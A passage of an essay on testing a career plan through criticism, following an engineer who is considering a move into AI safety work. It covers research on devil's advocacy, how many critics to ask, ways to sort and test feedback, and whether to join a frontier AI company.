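In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same objections in every condition. The accomplice was presented as either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions, and to more creative ones. Even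 the devil's advocate who believed the argument had no such effect, though the only difference from sincere dissent was that the experimenter had asked for the argument. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

These results are a reason to be cautious about hats, but they don't show that hats are useless. The experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether anyone made a better decision. The dissenters also followed a script, whereas a friend in a Hot Seat session can reply to what the engineer says.

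Studies by other researchers had more mixed results. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really favoured different options searched for information less one-sidedly than groups that used a devil's advocate. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups that had to keep dividing money between two options. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing choice. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) looked at groups in which each member had a different clue to the best solution. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict.

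An assigned role therefore seems better than an unstructured chat in at least some settings, and sincere disagreement is usually better still. A Hot Seat group can get some of both if, before anyone takes a hat, each critic writes down what they think is most likely to go wrong and says that they mean it. The protocol allows this, since it describes a hat as a guide and encourages critics to speak freely. The engineer should also try to include one person who already thinks the plan is a mistake.

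If no such person is available, the engineer could write the opposing case. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a company that chooses a stock to buy and then requires a memo explaining why the choice is wrong. The memo takes several days, and its writer has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth considers this close to real dissent, but that is an opinion about one company's practice. Writing such a memo would still demand far more of the engineer than ten minutes of playing devil's advocate.

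### How many critics to ask

Suppose a plan has one serious flaw and each critic has a 30% chance of spotting it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* critics spots it is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

Three critics catch the flaw 66% of the time and five catch it 83% of the time. The second critic adds 21 percentage points and the fifth adds only 7, so the first few critics help the most.

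Critics who share a mistaken belief are not independent. Imagine that half of all serious flaws come from beliefs that every critic holds, so nobody notices them, and that each critic has a 60% chance of spotting any other flaw. Each one still catches 30% of flaws overall, but extra critics help much less:

| Number of critics | Independent | Half of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
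| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |

In the second case, adding critics can't raise the figure above 50%. After asking three people from the same circle, the engineer would do better to ask someone outside it than two more people within it. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever critics share blind spots.

Critics can also influence one another. If they comment on a shared document, later critics will read the earlier comments first and may simply agree with them. The engineer should send each critic a separate copy and bring them together only after they have all replied.

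### Three critiques of the engineer's plan

The engineer sends the page to a friend and a peer, and the question about programme places to a specialist. The friend has worked at the next desk for three years:

> You finish things when somebody is waiting for them. You started two online courses by yourself last year and dropped both after a month. I'm worried about you spending six months alone with no deadline. Could you do this part-time, with someone to report to?

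The peer is a former programmer who resigned a year ago and now has a place on a research programme:

> I'd resign sooner. I studied on evenings and weekends for a year and learned less than I did in my first two months of studying full-time. AI is getting better at the easy research every month, so I wouldn't start slowly.

The specialist selects applicants for a different programme:

> I'd say one in twelve. We don't expect people to leave their jobs before applying. Many of the applicants we reject have a tidy project but can't explain why the question mattered. Have you considered research engineering? Safety teams need people to build and run experiments, and your four years would count for more there.

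The friend disputes the 0.6 chance of finishing a good project, which the engineer had thought was the safest step. Only someone who knew the engineer personally could have made that objection.

Some outside evidence supports the specialist's view. In the 2022 interview, the advisor Habiba Islam said that software engineers interested in AI safety often think they need a PhD, when engineering work in a safety team could be closer to their existing skills. In the 2023 forum discussion with Hoskin's team, someone who had applied to more than five fellowships reported 500% to 3,000% more applicants than places. That is an acceptance rate of about 3% to 17%, which includes one in twelve but not one in four. This is one applicant's report from three years ago, so the engineer still needs current figures from the programmes.

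Using the specialist's estimate and leaving the other two steps unchanged lowers the plan's chance of success from 7.5% to 2.5%. The peer gave no estimate with the advice to resign sooner, but is the only one of the three critics who has made the move.

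## Deciding which criticisms should change the plan

The engineer can't follow all three critics, because the friend recommends part-time study, the peer would resign sooner, and the specialist suggests a different kind of job. 80,000 Hours advises against responding hastily to negative feedback. If the reasons behind it are unclear, people can wait to see whether anyone else reacts the same way. Plans aimed at neglected problems are often unconventional, so some people will probably dislike even a good one.

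A repeated objection is more convincing when the critics reached it separately. The friend and the specialist have never met, but both give the engineer a reason not to resign and study alone. The friend remembers the engineer abandoning two courses, and the specialist's programme doesn't expect applicants to leave their jobs. The peer disagrees, but is relying on the experience of one person who resigned and got a place. People who resigned and never got in are probably harder to find, but the engineer should try to speak to one.

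### Sorting the comments

Most comments contain several claims, which need different responses. The engineer can check a fact straight away but has to test a prediction. Some disagreements come from different values, and no test will settle those.

| Comment | Kind | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes don't expect applicants to resign first | Fact | Read the conditions of the other programmes, since the specialist knows only one well |
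| The chance of a place is one in twelve | Estimate based on facts | Ask each programme how many people applied and how many got in |
| The engineer won't finish six months of solo study | Prediction | Try a short project |
| Full-time study works much better than evenings | Prediction | Try a few weeks of full-time work |
| Research engineering would be a better fit | Prediction | Apply for both kinds of role |
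| It is worth risking a year's savings on this | Values | Decide, together with anyone who depends on the money |

The peer's advice to resign sooner is hard to classify because it is partly a prediction about how fast the engineer would learn, but the peer may also be less worried about losing the savings. The engineer could ask whether the peer would still resign if full-time study were only slightly faster. If so, they disagree about risk, and more evidence about study methods won't resolve it.

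### The ladder of tests

For the claims that need investigating, 80,000 Hours suggests a "ladder" of tests, starting with those that take the least effort. The first two columns below show its example, and the third applies the ladder to the engineer.

| Test | Time | The engineer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Read career reviews and search online | 1–2 hours | Look up entry conditions and acceptance rates |
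| Speak to someone in the area | 2 hours | Talk to the specialist |
| Speak to three more people and read one or two books | 20 hours | Talk to a research engineer, a team leader and a rejected applicant |
| Do a project, volunteer or apply for jobs | 1–4 weeks | Reproduce a published result |
| Take a placement, internship or course | 2–24 months | Join a research programme |

The first three steps take about 24 hours in total, compared with about 1,000 hours for six months of full-time study. The original plan went almost straight to the full-time study.

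Applications are useful tests too, but people can misread the results. In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Lawsen described people who had applied for four very competitive jobs, reached the last or second-last round each time, and concluded that they weren't good enough. He thought they should apply for more. He suggested that someone with five first-round rejections get their CV checked for silly mistakes and then keep applying. If 20 applications for suitable jobs all failed early, it might be reasonable to stop trying to enter the field for now, though the right number of applications to make before stopping depends on the field.

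A calculation supports his caution. Assuming independent decisions, five rejections in a row would happen 24% of the time if the engineer's chance at each programme were one in four, and 65% of the time if it were one in twelve. Five rejections therefore favour the specialist's estimate only modestly. Twenty in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the probabilities would be 0.3% and 18%.

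### When to stop investigating

80,000 Hours recommends stopping when your best guess has stopped changing. Confidence is a poor guide to when to stop, because some questions can't be answered in the time available. Suppose the engineer's best guess moves from "resign and study" to "stay and apply", and three more conversations don't change it. It is probably time to act, even if the engineer still feels nervous.

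A best guess can also settle too early, for instance because the engineer has consulted only people who agree with each other. The rule assumes the person has already done the easiest and most informative tests. Decisions that require a large commitment or are hard to reverse also deserve more time. 80,000 Hours gives the example of medical school, which takes about seven years and could easily justify months of research.

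Lawsen would set a time limit before starting. He thought pure information-gathering should rarely take even 20% as long as the activity itself. By that standard, the engineer should spend less than a week researching a four-week project.

### How people use advice

People tend to give advice too little weight compared with their own first opinion. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger called this "egocentric discounting" in a 2000 paper. If the engineer gave 70% of the weight to their own estimate of one in four and 30% to the specialist's one in twelve, the result would be:

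0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.083 = 0.20

The specialist selects applicants, which the engineer has never done, so the answer should be much closer to one in twelve than a compromise of one in five would be.

Explaining a plan to someone may also improve it before they reply. Hall (2015), reviewing research on accountability, cites a 1999 paper by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock which found that accountability can make cognitive biases either weaker or stronger. An earlier edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide was therefore too broad in telling readers that having to justify their thinking to someone else "has been shown to reduce your degree of bias". In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. People become more self-critical when they expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks,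 and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

When people know their audience's views, the easiest response is to adopt them, but when they don't, they have to anticipate objections. *Do the Right Thing* found a related problem among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advert. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

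The 80,000 Hours claim is about reviewing a plan already under way. By then a person may have a year of choices to defend, so Tetlock's last condition is hard to meet. It is easier to meet before the engineer has resigned or told everyone about the plan. The engineer already knows what the first three critics think, so it would be better to explain the revised plan to a fourth person and ask them to withhold their opinion until the end.

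### Deference and shared beliefs

Some people instead accept advice too readily. Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that some readers saw technical AI safety research at the top of its career list and concluded they had to do it, however badly it suited them. Others suppressed their doubts about a recommended path because they assumed cleverer people had already worked everything out. Lawsen wanted them to take those doubts seriously, though he thought refusing to listen to anyone might be an even bigger mistake. He also told listeners to evaluate his own conclusions before accepting them.

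Some deference is reasonable because nobody can check everything, and the engineer has good reason to trust the specialist about acceptance rates. Trusting the specialist's advice to "become a research engineer" is riskier, because that depends on what the engineer is good at and enjoys. Before acting on that advice, the engineer should be able to explain the specialist's reasoning to the friend and say what would show it was wrong.

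When several critics agree, they may all be repeating the same source. Lawsen pointed out that many one-line opinions about careers come from the 80,000 Hours website. Someone who hears the same view from five friends may treat it as five pieces of evidence, even though all five got it from the same podcast. This is also why extra critics from one circle added so little in the earlier calculation. But people in a field may also agree because they are right, and an outsider may object out of ignorance. The engineer can ask each critic whether their view comes from first-hand experience or from someone else.

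Lawsen noticed another difficulty in groups that share an unusual view. If one person thinks something is 90% likely, a friend who thinks it is 75% likely can sound like a sceptic just by saying "less likely than that". Friends who all distrust conventional career advice can find it similarly hard to tell one of the group that they have gone too far. Asking for a probability makes a small disagreement easier to see.

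### Safety work at AI companies

The specialist's suggestion raises the question of whether to work at a company building the most powerful AI, since many safety teams that hire research engineers belong to these companies. The answer could depend on the choice of critics. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) gives its recommendation as "it's complicated".

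The case in favour is that these companies have the strongest models, the most computing power and many good collaborators. Universities struggle to compete. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. 80,000 Hours also thinks that some safety and security jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

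The main argument against working at an AI company is that most jobs there speed up AI development, which leaves less time to make the technology safe. 80,000 Hours adds that colleagues can change an employee's views through social influence as well as good arguments, and that high pay makes it harder to leave. Some opponents advise software engineers never to work at one. People who disagree reply that a company with no safety researchers is unlikely to build safe AI.

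*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) defends joining Anthropic in unusual detail. Carlsmith thinks the chance that AI destroys humanity's future is in the double digits, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But Carlsmith believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, partly because a leading company can set an example on safety, share evidence of danger and support regulation. Carlsmith also argues that one person's work there could be worthwhile even if this is wrong.

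Carlsmith takes several objections to joining Anthropic seriously. The company already employs many of the people who work on AI safety, and Carlsmith accepts that joining adds to this concentration. It could also be an echo chamber, and owning shares in it could discourage criticism. Carlsmith plans to keep talking to people with other views and to remain financially able to leave.

Jacob Coxon reached a different conclusion after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, writing in a post that neither company was "acting responsibly". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post.

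Three people who work on safety at AI companies would probably support the engineer joining one, because many of those who thought it wrong would never have applied or would have left. Three campaigners for a pause in AI development would probably oppose it. Coxon has supporters inside Anthropic, so a person's employer doesn't reveal all their opinions, but choosing critics by employer is still a poor way to get a balanced group. The engineer should talk to someone who joined, someone who left and someone who turned down an offer.

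80,000 Hours isn't a neutral judge either. It is part of the effective altruism movement, and Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. 80,000 Hours does warn people about these jobs, which suggests it doesn't simply promote the industry, but someone who shares Williams's concern would want a critic from outside the movement.

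Sorting the arguments helps here too. The engineer can find out what a particular job involves, but no four-week project can test the prediction that the company makes a catastrophe more likely. People who agreed on both points could still disagree about whether it is right to join a dangerous enterprise to make it safer. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense moral case for refusing work you believe is harmful, even if someone else would do it anyway.

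### Unusual plans and endless advice

Critics may discourage a good plan just because it is unusual. Hutchinson's advice to the woman who went on to found a successful charity shows that a sensible objection can still be wrong. The engineer can ask a critic who doubts the plan which step they expect to fail. "Nobody does it that way" may be a clue that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify a problem the engineer could fix.

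People in the AI safety community can instead feel pressure to choose work that their peers will see as valuable. Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours that she had wanted friends in effective altruism to see her doing obviously valuable work, which made ordinary jobs that build skills less attractive. Lawsen suggests asking what you would choose if you weren't trying to have an impact, and not ruling that option out straight away. An engineer who stays in a software job for a few more months may have to defend that choice to others in AI safety.

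Asking for advice can also become a way to avoid deciding. Six or seven years into her working life, Rodriguez had never kept a job longer than 12 months, partly because she kept considering others that might do more good. Lawsen suggests choosing the best option for a fixed period and treating staying as a strong default. He compares this to rowing, where you face backwards and go faster if you row hard for a minute before checking your direction. You could miss a better opportunity in the meantime, so he allows exceptions for someone with a very strong case for leaving.

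### What only a trial can show

None of the engineer's critics has seen the engineer do research. Their opinions can help with choosing a test, but they can't replace it.

Lawsen thinks people often leave themselves an excuse when they test a career. As a student, he prepared less for exams than his classmates, so he could always believe he would have done brilliantly if he had tried. Someone who reads about a new field for two hours a week can be just as uncertain six months later. Lawsen prefers a short, intense attempt. He liked one test for biosecurity careers, in which a person spends ten hours over a weekend summarising part of the field, then sends the result to people who can judge it.

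A badly designed trial can rule out a good career. Rodriguez pointed out that someone might struggle with independent research but do well with a manager. The engineer finishes work when somebody is waiting for it, so they should have someone to report to during the trial. Even then, four weeks is too short to show whether the engineer could become good at choosing research questions, a skill that may take years to learn.

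### Evidence on the effects of advising

80,000 Hours collects advisees' own reports of changed plans and satisfaction. It has also followed some of the largest career changes for years, and later lowered its rating of some of them. Following people for years is better than relying on a survey straight after a call, but it can't show what they would have done without advice.

There seems to be no controlled study of whether criticism improves career plans. Researchers could run one by asking several hundred people to write a plan, then giving criticism to a randomly chosen half. Because everyone would write a plan, any later difference between the groups would come from the criticism. Researchers could compare how many people in each group found suitable jobs and how much time and money they spent, but might have to wait years to learn whether those people's work did any good. For now, the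 case for criticism rests on experience, plausible reasoning and experiments on other kinds of decisions.

### The engineer's revised plan

The engineer decides to keep the job and take four weeks' leave, some of it unpaid, to work full-time on reproducing the main result of a published paper and then investigating one further question. The peer agrees to a call every Friday. Before starting, the engineer writes down that the project will have failed if the reproduction isn't working by the end of week three, or if no researcher thinks the further question was worth asking.

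If the project goes well, the engineer applies for research programmes and research engineering jobs, and resigns only after receiving an offer. If it goes badly, the engineer applies only for the jobs. The engineer reviews the plan after ten applications or nine months, whichever comes first.

This also deals with some of the peer's worry about delay, because the first application can now go out in about three months instead of about nine.

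The specialist's estimate of one in twelve was for a single programme. If the engineer applies to four and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one place is:

1 − (11/12)⁴ = 0.29

The true figure is probably lower, because a weakness in the application would count against the engineer everywhere. But the engineer's risk has changed more. Under the original plan, the engineer would have resigned with a 2.5% chance of reaching a research job. Now the engineer will resign only after getting a job or a place on a programme that the engineer guesses leads to a job half the time.

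| Assumption | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The engineer has to resign before applying | Removed |
| Savings will last through study and applications | Removed |
| Six months of solo study will produce a good project | Replaced by a four-week test with weekly calls |
| A software employer will hire the engineer after a gap | Removed, unless the engineer takes a programme place and finds no job afterwards |
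| The engineer is good at research | Partly tested |
| A programme or employer will make an offer | Remains, but rejection costs much less |
| A programme place will lead to a job | Remains |
| AI won't soon do the work the engineer is training for | Remains |
| AI safety is the right problem to work on | Remains |

None of the three critics questioned the last assumption. The peer and the specialist have both chosen to work in AI safety, and the friend knows little about it. The engineer still needs to ask someone who understands the field and has decided to work on something else.
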